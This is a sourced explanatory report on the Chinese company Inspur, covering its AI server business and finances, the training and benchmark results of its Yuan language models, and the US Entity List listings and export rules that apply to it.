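# Inspur Group: AI servers, the Yuan language models and US export controls

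## Inspur's business and its place in China's AI hardware supply

Inspur (浪潮, Langchao) is a Chinese group of computer companies based in Jinan, the capital of Shandong province. It dates from 1983, released its first server in 1993 and took its present English name in 2006. It sells servers, storage, cloud services and business software, and it publishes the Yuan family of language models. It matters to AI mainly because it makes AI servers, which are computers built around several accelerator chips that companies use to train or run AI models. Most of these accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units), and the American company Nvidia designs most of the GPUs.

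### The group and the server maker

Inspur Group, based in Jinan, is the parent of Inspur Electronic Information (浪潮信息, or IEIT Systems in English), which makes the servers and is listed in Shenzhen. According to the server maker's annual report for 2025, *2025 年年度报告* (2026), Inspur Group is a state-owned legal person and held 32.12% of the shares at the end of that year. The next largest holder had 2.40%. The company states that it keeps its staff, assets, accounts and business separate from its controlling shareholder's. However, one of its directors chairs another company with the Inspur name and is paid by it.

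The group's business extends well beyond servers. Hong Kong-listed Inspur Digital Enterprise Technology also names Inspur Group as its ultimate holding company, and Aivres, a California server maker, was formerly called Inspur Systems. Sales figures for "Inspur" in news stories are nearly always for Inspur Electronic Information alone.

The difference between Inspur Group and Inspur Electronic Information also matters in US law. Export controls require government permission, called a licence, before certain goods, software or know-how may leave a country or reach certain buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It also keeps the Entity List, which names parties to whom nobody may send items subject to the EAR without a licence. BIS added Inspur Group to the list in March 2023 and Inspur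 Electronic Information in March 2025.

### From the chip to the cloud

Companies such as Nvidia and, in China, Huawei design the chips for AI servers, and specialised factories make them. Server makers buy the chips and assemble them with the other parts. *Worldwide Server Market finished 2025 with an all-time record of 444 billion* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026), a release from the market research firm IDC, lists a server's components as processors, a motherboard, memory, storage, power supplies, network interfaces and an operating system. Cloud and internet companies install the servers in data centres, by the thousand in large ones, and train their own models on them or rent them out.

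Inspur's own contribution to a server includes the boards, the casing and the links between chips. One of its 2025 machines holds 16 full-size accelerator cards in standard slots, enough to run the complete DeepSeek model with its 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets). A model of that size does not fit on one chip, so engineers spread it over many. The chips have to exchange intermediate results for every word they produce, so slow links leave expensive chips idle.

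Inspur says its air-cooled cabinets can handle up to 50 kilowatts and its liquid-cooled ones up to 130. In its newest design, the coolant boils and carries heat away as vapour, which the company says can remove more than 3,000 watts from a single chip. Inspur also assembles whole sites, and reports that it built a 10-megawatt computing centre from prefabricated modules in 120 days.

Inspur cannot supply the accelerators itself, and much of a server's price goes to other firms. 浪潮信息 reported server sales of 154.6 billion yuan in 2025 against costs of 147.6 billion, a gross margin of 4.5%. Its largest supplier received 33% of its total purchasing spending (54 billion yuan) and its second largest 27% (43 billion). The company does not name either. At least one is probably a chip designer or a distributor of its chips, though this is a guess based only on the size of the payments. Inspur can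 design a new board around a different chip, but only if a good one is for sale.

Its customers are just as concentrated. The largest accounted for 39% of sales in 2025, or 65 billion yuan, and the next three for 9% to 11% each. The company identifies them only by number, but very few buyers in China place orders of that size, so they are most likely the big internet and cloud companies. If one of them decided to wait for a different chip, the effect would be visible in Inspur's results for the year.

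### Market share

IDC ranked Inspur Electronic Information third in the world server market in the last quarter of 2025, with 4.1% of revenue, tied with Lenovo and behind the American makers Dell and Supermicro. Two quarters later it had dropped to fifth. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) puts its share at 2.4% for April to June 2026, down from 4.0% a year earlier. Dell had 13.4%, Supermicro 6.1%, Lenovo 5.1% and Hewlett Packard Enterprise 3.5%. More than half of the market went to manufacturers that sell unbranded servers directly to large cloud companies.

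Neither IDC release ranks server makers within China or for AI servers alone, but the second gives enough data to calculate Inspur's maximum possible share of the Chinese server market. Customers in China bought $26.4 billion worth of servers in that quarter, and IDC puts Inspur's worldwide sales at $4.0 billion. Even if all of those sales had been in China, Inspur's share there would have been about 15%. The same calculation for the second quarter of 2025 gives a maximum of about 24%.

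That steep decline may not be real. *未延续第二季度599%增速！服务器龙头浪潮信息Q3净利同比增43%，单季营收、净利环比也下滑* (文, 2026), a story in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, gives the company's own revenue for the second quarter of 2026 as 48.9 billion yuan. The company had reported 33.3 billion a year earlier, so its sales rose by 47% over a period in which IDC's figures show an 8% fall. At roughly 7 yuan to the dollar, the company's figure is close to IDC's for 2025 ($4.8 billion against $4.4 billion) but far above it for 2026 ($7.0 billion against $4.0 billion). Storage and network equipment make up only 6 or 7% of revenue, too little to explain the gap. Perhaps IDC dates sales differently, or credits some machines to other makers. Until someone explains the difference, the 2.4% is poor evidence that Inspur is losing ground.

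Inspur's rivals in China include Lenovo, H3C and Huawei, which puts its own accelerators into its servers. H3C reports revenue of 76.0 billion yuan for 2025, up 38%, in *Unisplendour Corporation Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026). That is less than half of Inspur Electronic Information's total. 陈 and 刘 (2025), analysts at the broker Kaiyuan Securities, call Inspur the leading AI server maker in China in *存货和合同负债彰显下游高景气*. That description fits Inspur's size but is not a measurement.

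### Revenue and profit since 2023

The figures below come from the company's 2025 annual report and, for 2026, from 文's account of its third-quarter report. Net profit means profit attributable to the company's shareholders. The company has restated its 2023 and 2024 figures to include an acquired business that was already under the same ownership.

| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change on a year earlier | Net profit (billion yuan) | Change on a year earlier | Profit as share of revenue |
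|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 66.0 | – | 1.77 | – | 2.7% |
| 2024 | 115.0 | +74% | 2.29 | +30% | 2.0% |
| 2025 | 164.8 | +43% | 2.41 | +5% | 1.5% |
| January–September 2026 | 129.3 | +7% | 3.93 | +165% | 3.0% |

The revenue series begins in the year of the parent's listing, so it has no earlier year for comparison. But revenue grew two and a half times between 2023 and 2025, which a server maker could not have managed without access to enough processors and accelerators.

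The company reports sales in yuan and by product line, not by chip, so its reports don't show which accelerators it used. In 2025 it sold only 4% more units than in 2024, but revenue rose by 43%, so average revenue per unit rose from about 91,000 yuan to about 126,000. A shift towards AI servers would raise the average, since servers with GPUs cost an average of $170,200 in mid-2026, compared with $13,000 for those without, according to figures from Stolarski and colleagues. But Nvidia chips bought under licence, Nvidia chips from old stock, Chinese chips and more expensive memory would all raise revenue in the same way.

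Quarterly revenue is a poor guide to the effect of the US listing on Inspur's server business. Revenue fell from 46.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025 to 33.3 billion in the second, just after BIS listed the server maker itself. It then recovered to 40.5 billion and 44.1 billion in the next two quarters, with the listing still in force. Four customers place more than two thirds of the orders, so swings of this size can occur without US restrictions.

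Inspur's revenue and profit were lower in the third quarter of 2025 than a year before, which 陈 and 刘 attribute mainly to the "backdoor" affair over Nvidia's H20. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to fit within US limits on chip performance, and in the summer of 2025 Chinese regulators questioned the company about alleged security holes in it. If the two analysts are right, Inspur's customers were still counting on H20 machines some months after the March 2025 listing, and Beijing's suspicion of the chip delayed the sales. This is one broker's judgement, but it suggests that US controls may not explain every bad quarter.

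Good quarters are no easier to interpret. 黄 (2026) reports in *AI服务器龙头浪潮信息，前三季度净利预增超1.5倍* that 浪潮信息's net profit rose by 270% year on year to 2.95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, while revenue rose by only 5%, to 84.4 billion yuan. In its forecast for those months, *2026 年半年度业绩预告* (2026), the company credited a strong market, new products, higher added value and better security of supply, but did not mention chips or export controls.

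Brokers explain the results differently. 中财网's *浪潮信息Q3利润翻倍增长 AI服务器交付加速在即* (2026), a financial website's digest of unnamed brokers' notes, attributes the profit growth to higher-margin storage and network equipment and to cheap parts bought earlier, and the weaker third quarter to foreign chip policy. The same site's digest from a day earlier, *浪潮信息Q3利润环比下滑但盈利质量跃升* (2026), attributes the weaker quarter to fading gains on inventory. Both are weak evidence. In April, another Kaiyuan note, 刘 (2026), *收入高增长，推出超节点支撑多 Agent规模化落地*, had cut its full-year 2026 profit forecast to 3.3 billion yuan because AI servers were squeezing margins, but the company passed that figure in the first nine months of the year.

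The explanation based on inventory has the most evidence. IDC found that memory prices were driving up the price of servers of every kind in 2026, which benefits a maker holding many parts bought at last year's prices. Inspur was in that position. Its inventory stood at 46.5 billion yuan at the end of 2025, 56% of its total assets, and had reached 118.7 billion by the end of September 2026, according to the second digest. Some of this could be accelerators bought ahead of tighter rules. It could equally be memory, or finished machines on their way to customers, who had paid 19.5 billion yuan in advance by the end of 2025.

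In its annual report, 浪潮信息 lists import and export restrictions by "some countries" as a business risk that could affect its purchases of materials abroad. It does not quantify the risk, and the passage does not mention the United States or the Entity List.

### Chinese chips and linked systems

Chinese buyers have moved a long way towards Chinese accelerators. Companies shipped about 4 million accelerator cards in China in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market as Nvidia's lead* (2026), citing IDC data reviewed by Reuters. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million (55%), the American company AMD 160,000 (4%) and Chinese designers 1.65 million (41%). Among the Chinese designers, Huawei supplied 812,000, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and the chip company Cambricon about 116,000 each. Local governments were building computing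 centres that year, many under an unwritten instruction to buy Chinese chips.

Inspur can build servers with chips from Chinese designers when it cannot get Nvidia's. However, the largest of these designers, Huawei, also competes with Inspur in servers.

Inspur's main answer is the Metabrain SD200 (元脑 SD200), introduced in August 2025, which links 64 Chinese AI chips so that they work as a single machine. In an ordinary cluster, a chip that needs data from a chip in another server has to send a request over the network and wait for the reply. The SD200 removes most of that wait with what Inspur calls memory-semantic communication across several host computers, which lets a chip read and write a distant chip's memory much as it would its own. Linking the chips also gets around their individual limits, since 64 modest accelerators with fast links can run a model too large for any one of them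 to hold.

Inspur Information reports that one SD200 can hold a single model with 4 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model would take up 4 terabytes, or about 62 gigabytes per chip. The machine produces a token (a word or piece of a word) every 7.3 milliseconds when running DeepSeek R1, or about 137 a second, which the company calls the fastest in China. A sister system, the HC1000, links a larger number of Chinese chips and is designed for low cost instead of speed. Inspur says the HC1000 costs less than 1 yuan to run per million tokens.

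These are Inspur's own measurements, and they cover only running models. The annual report has no comparable figure for training a model on the SD200. Inspur does not disclose whose chips the machine uses, referring only to "local AI chips", so an outsider cannot tell whether the design depends on Huawei, one of the smaller firms or several suppliers.

Sales are even harder to judge. In October 2026, the brokers in 中财网's digest still expected volume deliveries of such linked systems to begin in the fourth quarter. Brokers in the next day's digest described the supply of Chinese AI chips as still recovering, and Inspur's AI server business as just emerging from a period of "waiting for chips". If that is accurate, Chinese accelerators were scarce for Inspur too, and the SD200 had contributed little to the revenue in the table above.

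## The Yuan language models: what Inspur's papers report

Inspur released Yuan 1.0, the first of its Yuan language models, in autumn 2021. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes a 245.7-billion-parameter network and a 5-terabyte collection of filtered Chinese text. The network is dense, meaning that it uses all of its parameters to process every token. Its design largely follows that of GPT-3, a mainly English model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI had published a year earlier.

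### Fitting the model to the machines

A single copy of Yuan 1.0 took up 304 GPUs during training. Wu and colleagues calculated how much time each way of dividing the work among the GPUs would waste, and chose the model's shape based on the results.

Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer among eight GPUs, which must pool their results four times per layer in every training step. The ratio of computing time to communication time grows with h + S/6, where h is the layer's width and S is the length of text the model reads at once, so the GPUs spend more of their time computing when layers are wider or texts are longer.

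Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers, in order, across several machines. Later machines idle until the first small batch reaches them. With p stages and m small batches, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the computing time, so a very deep model, which needs many stages, wastes more time.

Data parallelism runs several copies of the whole pipeline on different texts and combines their updates. Large batches help here, but overly large ones make training numerically unstable, so the team kept each batch below 10 million tokens.

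These rules favour a wide, fairly shallow network. Yuan 1.0 has 76 layers, each 16,384 units wide, while GPT-3 has 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide. The engineers put two layers in each of 38 stages, gave each stage eight GPUs and ran seven copies of the model, for a total of 2,128 GPUs. Each copy handled 480 small batches per step, so the formula predicts idle time of 37/480, or 7.7%, of computing time. In *YUAN 2.0*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used a fuller version of this timing model to break down one step of the run. They estimated 2.83 seconds of pipeline idling for 36.68 seconds of computing, which is also 7.7%. They predicted 44.3 seconds for the whole step and measured 46.2. The GPUs ran at 45% of their theoretical peak.

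### Filtering the text

Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Inspur started with 866 terabytes of pages from 2017 to 2021, and added news collections, encyclopedias and 4 terabytes of books. The software first removed page code and dropped any article with fewer than 30 Chinese characters or less than 60% Chinese text. That left 12.2 terabytes of the Common Crawl material. The software also checked for 9,759 "sensitive words". It removed the whole article if it found a word from the "black" list, but only the paragraph if the word was from the "blue" list.

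In a second pass, a smaller language model sorted the remaining text into good text, poor text and advertisements. This pass removed about 2 terabytes, half of it advertising. Human reviewers sampled the advertisements and judged only about 1.6% of them high quality, so the team discarded them all.

### Test scores, and how the prompts raised them

In a zero-shot test, the model gets a question without worked examples, while in a few-shot test the prompt includes a few. Neither involves further training, unlike fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's parameters for a particular task.

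To sort a headline about interest rates into "finance" or "sport", for example, the tester inserts each label into a sentence such as "This news is about ..." and picks the label to which the model gives the higher probability. But "sport" may get a higher probability simply because the word is common in the model's training text. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues used a method they call calibration. They also measured each label's probability with the headline left blank, and divided the first probability by the second. If, to use invented numbers, "sport" gets 30% both with and without the headline, its ratio is 1. If "finance" gets 20% with the headline and 5% without, its ratio is 4, so "finance" is chosen. The researchers also expanded each label into five synonyms, so that the result would depend less on one word.

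The two changes together raised the full model's accuracy from 54.3% to 86.9% on product reviews, from 38.0% to 48.0% on scientific subjects and from 53.3% to 57.2% on news topics. The review task has only two possible answers, so without the changes the largest Yuan model did little better than chance. Few-shot examples didn't always help, and on a task with 118 categories they lowered the model's accuracy to nearly chance level.

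Yuan topped two Chinese leaderboards at the time, ZeroCLUE (zero-shot) and FewCLUE (few-shot, where Inspur used fine-tuning), but Inspur submitted small versions with 13 billion parameters. The ZeroCLUE entry scored 59.0, against 82.5 for humans. Inspur compared the 245.7-billion-parameter model with rivals mainly on two question-answering tests. On WebQA, it scored 40.5, against 30.7 for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 and 9.8 for Huawei's PanGu-α. On CMRC2018, it scored 27.4, against 16.6 for ERNIE 3.0 and 10.4 for PanGu-α. The PanGu-α scores are for its 13-billion-parameter version, not its largest.

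The researchers also asked people to judge whether a person or the model had written each text. They picked 24 of the model's texts (4 couplets, 5 poems, 5 news articles, 5 stories and 5 dialogues) to present alongside human ones, and collected 83 valid questionnaires. Readers were right 49.16% of the time, about the same as guessing. For news they were right only 42.12% of the time, so they more often took the model's articles for human work.

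That is a real but narrow result for 2021. The choice of the 24 texts matters more than the number of readers, which was 83. The researchers chose the texts "arbitrarily", and the five news articles among them can't represent everything the model might write. Most of the readers the team interviewed simply marked the better text as human. The long texts were only about 300 tokens, and the team acknowledges that the model repeats itself in pieces of more than 1,000 characters.

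### What the training cost

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token: two to run the text through the model and four to work out how each parameter should change. Yuan 1.0 trained on about 180 billion tokens, so the usual estimate is

6 × 245.7 billion × 180 billion ≈ 2.65 × 10²³ operations.

One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so this comes to about 3,070 petaflop/s-days. Wu and colleagues give 4,095 because they multiply by 8 instead of 6. The GPUs discarded intermediate results to save memory and recomputed them later, which added a second forward pass. Both figures are correct, but only the lower one measures how much training the model received.

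The choice of factor affects the comparison with GPT-3, which the paper's table lists at 3,640 petaflop/s-days. That figure matches a factor of 6 and the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI reported. On the same basis, Yuan 1.0 used about 16% less training compute than GPT-3, although it was 40% larger. The figure for the largest PanGu-α, which has 200 billion parameters, is 796 petaflop/s-days, which implies only about 43 billion tokens at a factor of 8. Yuan 1.0 also had the lowest training loss (prediction error) of the three, but loss depends on the language and on how the text is split into tokens, so it can't be used to rank a Chinese model against an English one.

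The papers do not name the GPU, but their figures suggest it was probably Nvidia's A100, the company's leading data-centre chip in 2021. At 46.2 seconds per step, the run would have taken about two weeks, with each GPU doing about 138 trillion operations a second. If that was 45% of the GPU's peak, the peak was about 306 trillion, close to the A100's 312 trillion.

Yuan 1.0 was trained on only 0.73 tokens per parameter. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that model size and training text should grow together, and the usual rule of thumb from that work is about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, the same computation would have been better used on a model of about 47 billion parameters and 940 billion tokens. Inspur probably had enough text, since 5 terabytes is something like 1.7 trillion Chinese characters. GPT-3 was also short of data by this standard,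 with 1.7 tokens per parameter, so Inspur's mistake was common at the time, though more extreme than GPT-3's. Inspur's 13-billion-parameter models, the ones on the leaderboards, were trained on 23 tokens per parameter.

### From "largest in the world" to "not ready"

Inspur's publicity for Yuan 1.0 emphasized its size. The company's press release, as carried in AIwire's *Inspur AI Research Presents Yuan 1.0 Language Model* (2021), described it as the largest language model in the world, though the headline of the version on Inspur's own newswire page claimed only "one of the world's largest". The paper claims the record only for "singleton" (dense) models and mentions sparse models with more than a trillion parameters. News coverage such as TechNode's *Inspur unveils GPT-3 equivalent for Chinese language* (2021) compared Yuan 1.0's parameter count directly with GPT-3's.

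Sixteen months later Inspur was much less confident. In February 2023, shortly before the US added its parent to the Entity List, the company replied to letters of concern by saying that Yuan 1.0 was not ready for mass deployment in the short term and still performed worse than ChatGPT, according to TechNode's *Inspur says Yuan 1.0 not ready for mass deployment* (2023). A publicly traded company has little reason to talk down its product, so this statement probably deserves more weight than the launch claims.

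The gap had several likely causes besides the shortage of training text. OpenAI had used human feedback to fine-tune ChatGPT to follow instructions, while the 2021 paper describes no such step for the full Yuan model. Wu and colleagues wrote in the Yuan 2.0 paper that the earlier model had been trained on little material involving logic and struggled with coding and calculation. Parameter count reflects none of these differences, and Inspur's own results had already given reason to doubt it as a guide to performance. With the same calibration and label expansion, its 13-billion-parameter model scored 88.1% on product reviews, 47.5% on scientific subjects and 57.0% on news topics, almost the same as the full model.

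Inspur says its research institute exists to explore "cognitive intelligence" and promote AI in industry, but the papers suggest a more practical reason for a server maker to train models. An engineer who can predict the length of a training step to within a few percent can also estimate how much a faster link or a larger memory would help before anyone builds the server. A successful run on 2,128 GPUs is also a good demonstration for customers who want to do the same. According to labindex, an anonymous website, building servers in turn gives the model team an advantage in tuning for hardware.

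### Yuan 2.0 and the move to experts

The table lists the main releases since then. The computation figures are estimates based on the model sizes and token counts in the papers. They use the factor of 6 throughout, count only the parameters active for each token, and leave out training on images and any later fine-tuning.

| Model | Date | Parameters (billion) | Active per token (billion) | Training tokens (billion) | Petaflop/s-days |
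|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan 1.0 | September 2021 | 245.7 | 245.7 | 180 | 3,070 |
| Yuan 2.0 (largest) | November 2023 | 102.6 | 102.6 | 288 | 2,050 |
| Yuan 2.0-M32 | May 2024 | 40 | 3.7 | 2,000 | 510 |
| Yuan3.0 Flash | December 2025 | 40 | 3.7 | about 3,000 | 770 |
| Yuan3.0 Ultra | March 2026 | 1,010 | 68.8 | 2,200 | 10,500 |

Yuan 2.0 came in sizes of 2, 51 and 102 billion parameters. It mainly changed attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs each token against the others. Ordinary attention has no built-in preference for nearby words, so Wu and colleagues blended each token with the previous two before applying attention. In a small trial, this cut the test loss by 3.5%. Size made surprisingly little difference on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The 102-billion-parameter model solved 67.1%, the 51-billion one 66.5% and the 2-billion one 54.9%.

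The change in training method may be more relevant to Inspur's position. The team dropped tensor parallelism because it needs very fast links between chips, and gave the early pipeline stages fewer layers so that they would not run out of memory. By the team's formula, cutting link speed from 400 to 100 gigabytes a second on 96 chips would lengthen a training step from 270 to 370 seconds with the old method, but leave it at 246 seconds with the new one. The US rules of October 2022 restricted chips partly by link speed, so the new method would suit a company limited to chips with slower links. But slower links are also cheaper, and the paper does not mention export controls.

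With Yuan 2.0-M32, Inspur switched to a mixture of experts. Each layer has 32 sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks two of them for each token, so most of the model is unused for any given token. In *Yuan 2.0-M32*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced a router that takes account of how the experts relate to one another instead of scoring each separately. It lowered test loss slightly, from 2.117 to 2.109. Increasing the number of experts from 8 to 32 lowered the loss more, by 3.6%. M32 solved 74.4% of HumanEval, more than the dense 102-billion-parameter model, with about a quarter of the computation.

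Inspur's published models used less computation in 2023 and 2024 than in 2021. This is weak evidence that US controls caused a chip shortage, because M32 performed better with less computation and the whole field was moving towards smaller models and more text.

### Yuan 3.0 against other Chinese models

The Yuan 3.0 papers carry the name YuanLab.ai, which according to labindex is the new name of Inspur's AI institute. The author lists support this, since Jiangang Luo, Xudong Zhao and Tong Yu appear on both the 2021 paper and the Yuan 3.0 Ultra paper.

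Yuan3.0 Flash, which also reads images, came out on 30 December 2025, according to its model card, *Yuan 3.0 Multimodal Foundation Model* (2025). It uses a new technique meant to stop "overthinking", where a model keeps checking an answer after getting it right. In *Yuan3.0 Flash*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reward the model for reaching a correct answer, for ending on one, and for checking itself only a few times. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, this reduced the output to 7,505 tokens, against 13,781 with an ordinary length penalty, with slightly higher accuracy.

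In its reasoning mode, Flash scored 47.6% on AIME against 91.4% for DeepSeek's R1, and 29.8% against 73.3% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. These results do not support the abstract's claim of accuracy "comparable to frontier model". Flash is a far smaller model, though, and used about a third to a half as many tokens.

Ultra followed on 4 March 2026, according to its model card, *Yuan3.0 Ultra Multimodal Foundation Large Language Model* (2026). It appears to be the newest Yuan model. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Yuan3.0 Ultra*, began training with 1,515 billion parameters and removed a third of them during training. They had noticed that, after an unstable early period, the same experts in each layer kept receiving most of the tokens while others received almost none. Once the ranking of experts by load settled, they deleted those with loads far below average (under 20% or 40%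 of it, depending on the layer), provided that their group handled no more than a tenth of the layer's tokens. They then spread the busy experts evenly across the chips. Speed per chip rose by 49%, from 62.1 to 92.6 trillion operations a second.

The measurement used 824 "AI chips", whose maker the paper doesn't name. If the whole run used those chips at that speed, it would have taken at least four and a half months. So Inspur, or someone working with it, had a sizeable cluster after the US listings, but the paper doesn't show whether the chips were American or Chinese.

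Ultra does best on office work. It scored 68.2% on ChatRAG, a test of answering questions from documents, well ahead of the 53.6% for Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On table reading it trailed Kimi, 62.3% to 66.2%. On general tests, it came last against three Chinese open models, all running without extended reasoning:

| Test | Yuan3.0 Ultra | Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2.5 |
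|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 76.1 | 84.2 | – | 87.4 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 93.1 | 96.9 | 97.5 | 96.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91.4 | 97.1 | 93.1 | 97.3 |
| MBPP (programming) | 82.0 | 91.3 | 86.8 | 94.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.8 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 90.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 71.9 | 85.2 | 82.0 | 83.5 |

These figures are Inspur's own, from March 2026, so they are unlikely to be unfair to Ultra. Models with a trillion parameters were not unusual by then. A month earlier, Shanghai AI Laboratory had released Intern-S1-Pro, a scientific model of the same size that uses only about 22 billion parameters per token, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). Ultra uses three times as many, so it needs more computation to produce each token.

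Too little training text may again be part of the problem. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had trained V3, a model two thirds the size of Ultra, on 14.8 trillion tokens, almost seven times Ultra's 2.2 trillion.

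## The US rules on Inspur: the 2023 listing and what followed

The US government first singled out Inspur Group in June 2020, when the Pentagon included it in a list of 20 companies that it said the Chinese military owned or controlled. The law behind the list allowed the president to impose sanctions on these companies, but the list itself did not restrict exports. About a week later, Intel, then the dominant maker of server processors, paused shipments to Inspur, although no US rule yet barred sales to the company. Intel said it had to adjust its supply chain to comply with US law and expected the pause to last less than two weeks.

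### The listing of 2 March 2023

In March 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Inspur Group and 36 other organisations to the Entity List. BIS (2023) accused the group of obtaining, or trying to obtain, American goods to help modernize China's armed forces. Since 2 March 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send Inspur Group any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), including ordinary products such as desktop processors. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, so the applicant has to persuade it to make an exception.

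Inspur Group's entry also carries footnote 4, which triggers a version of the foreign direct product rule. The EAR normally cover goods in the United States, US-made goods anywhere, and foreign goods with more than a small share of US content. The foreign direct product rule adds goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. For footnote 4 companies, section 734.9(e)(2) of the regulations works as follows:

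1. Someone makes an item outside the United States, either directly from certain US technology or software for electronics, computing or telecommunications, or in a plant whose major equipment is itself a product of such technology.
2. The seller knows, or has good reason to know, that a footnote 4 company is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user. It is also enough to know that the item will go into a part or machine that such a company makes, buys or orders.
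3. If both conditions hold, the item is subject to the EAR, and the seller needs the licence that the Entity List entry requires.

A memory chip from a South Korean factory, for example, meets the first condition, because the factory almost certainly uses American chipmaking machines. The manufacturer therefore needs a US licence to sell the chip to Inspur Group, even if it has never been in the United States and no American company is involved in the sale.

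### Why the server maker stayed off the list

Footnote 4 widened the range of goods that the 2023 listing covered, but not the range of companies. BIS has long treated a separately incorporated subsidiary as legally distinct from its parent, so a listing covers a company's own branches but covers a subsidiary only if the subsidiary has its own entry.

The 2023 entry for Inspur Group gives two aliases, "Inspur Group" and "IGL", and one address, 1036 Langchao Road in Jinan. It doesn't mention Inspur Electronic Information, although in the same notice BIS listed three companies from the Chinese genetics group BGI and two from the network chip maker Centec. BIS did not explain why it treated Inspur differently.

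Suppliers such as AMD and Nvidia could therefore keep selling to Inspur Electronic Information, provided they did not know the goods were for Inspur Group. Separately, BIS had required a licence since October 2022 to send the most powerful AI chips to anyone in China, so the server maker could not freely buy Nvidia's A100 or H100, regardless of the listing. It could buy ordinary server processors and the weaker accelerators that Nvidia designed for China, first the A800 and H800 and later the H20.

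AMD and Nvidia do not publish their sales to Inspur, but they probably kept selling to it, since the server maker's revenue grew by 74% in 2024, the first full year after its parent's listing. The 2023 listing, then, mattered less to the server business than the controls on chips for China as a whole.

### Six subsidiaries in March 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed most of this gap on 25 March 2025. Its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) adds the server maker, Inspur Electronic Information, and five other companies: the Beijing and Hong Kong companies that share its name, Inspur (HK) Electronics, Inspur Software and Inspur Taiwan. The server maker's entry includes the name IEIT Systems and gives the same Langchao Road address as its parent, Inspur Group.

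BIS gave a more specific reason than in 2023. It found that the six subsidiaries had contributed to Inspur's development of supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire US items for supercomputer projects "for the Chinese government and/or military". All six have a footnote 4 designation. BIS reviews licence applications for them under a policy of denial, which is stricter than the presumption of denial for their parent.

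On paper, this was far more serious than the 2023 listing. Anyone sending the server maker Intel or AMD processors, H20s or, because of footnote 4, most foreign memory chips now needed a licence, which BIS intended to refuse. Without any of these parts, the company would have had to rebuild its product line around Chinese ones within months. But Inspur Electronic Information's revenue was at least 33 billion yuan in every quarter of 2025.

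Old stock, Chinese chips and unannounced licences may explain part of this. Other companies may have bought parts that ended up in Inspur's servers, lawfully or not. A subsidiary that BIS has not listed can still buy American goods for its own use, as long as no listed company is a party to the deal. The notices do not show which of these explanations apply.

### What the notices prove

To list a company, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

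BIS does not publish the "articulable facts" about Inspur. In 2023 it explained the listing of Inspur Group and five other organisations in a single sentence. The five included the AI company 4Paradigm, the processor designer Loongson and a marine science laboratory in Qingdao. BIS's accompanying press release, *Commerce Adds 37 to Entity List for Unsafeguarded Nuclear and Missile-Related Activities* (2023), adds nothing about Inspur. BIS gave more detail elsewhere in the 2023 notice, writing that one Centec company hosts military exhibitions and advertises military uses for its products, which an outsider can check. The 2025 notice on Inspur does not name a supercomputer, a military unit, a type of chip or a date.

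The notices therefore settle Inspur's legal position but are weak evidence of what it did. Officials from several departments may have seen intelligence that they cannot publish, so it would be wrong to dismiss the accusation. But an outsider can't tell from it whether military work was a large part of Inspur's business or a handful of contracts. BIS also does not allege that the purchases were illegal. Many of them could have been lawful when Inspur made them, since most US processors needed no licence for a Chinese buyer before the listings. The phrase "government and/or military" could also include a supercomputer for a civilian agency.

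The passage on trade restrictions in Inspur Electronic Information's 2025 annual report does not address the accusation about military supercomputers.

### Headquarters and ownership

Besides listing particular companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote rules that apply to Chinese companies in general. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) was published in October and took effect on 17 November. Until then, a Chinese company could avoid the ban on advanced AI chips by having them sent to a subsidiary in another country. The new rule requires a licence to send such chips to any company headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Sending an H100 to an Inspur Group subsidiary in Singapore, for example, would require a licence even though the subsidiary isn't on the Entity List.

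In January 2025 the Biden administration moved the part of this requirement covering the most powerful chips into its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that system, and exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not reply in writing until 31 May 2026, when its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied. BIS also allowed genuine data centre operators to continue using and servicing the chips they already had, until further notice. This suggests that BIS expected some chips to have reached Chinese-owned sites abroad during the year of confusion.

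Under the guidance, the requirement applies to all destinations "outside the United States". A sale inside the country is not an export, so these rules do not prevent a California company with a Chinese parent, such as Aivres, from buying Nvidia chips in the United States.

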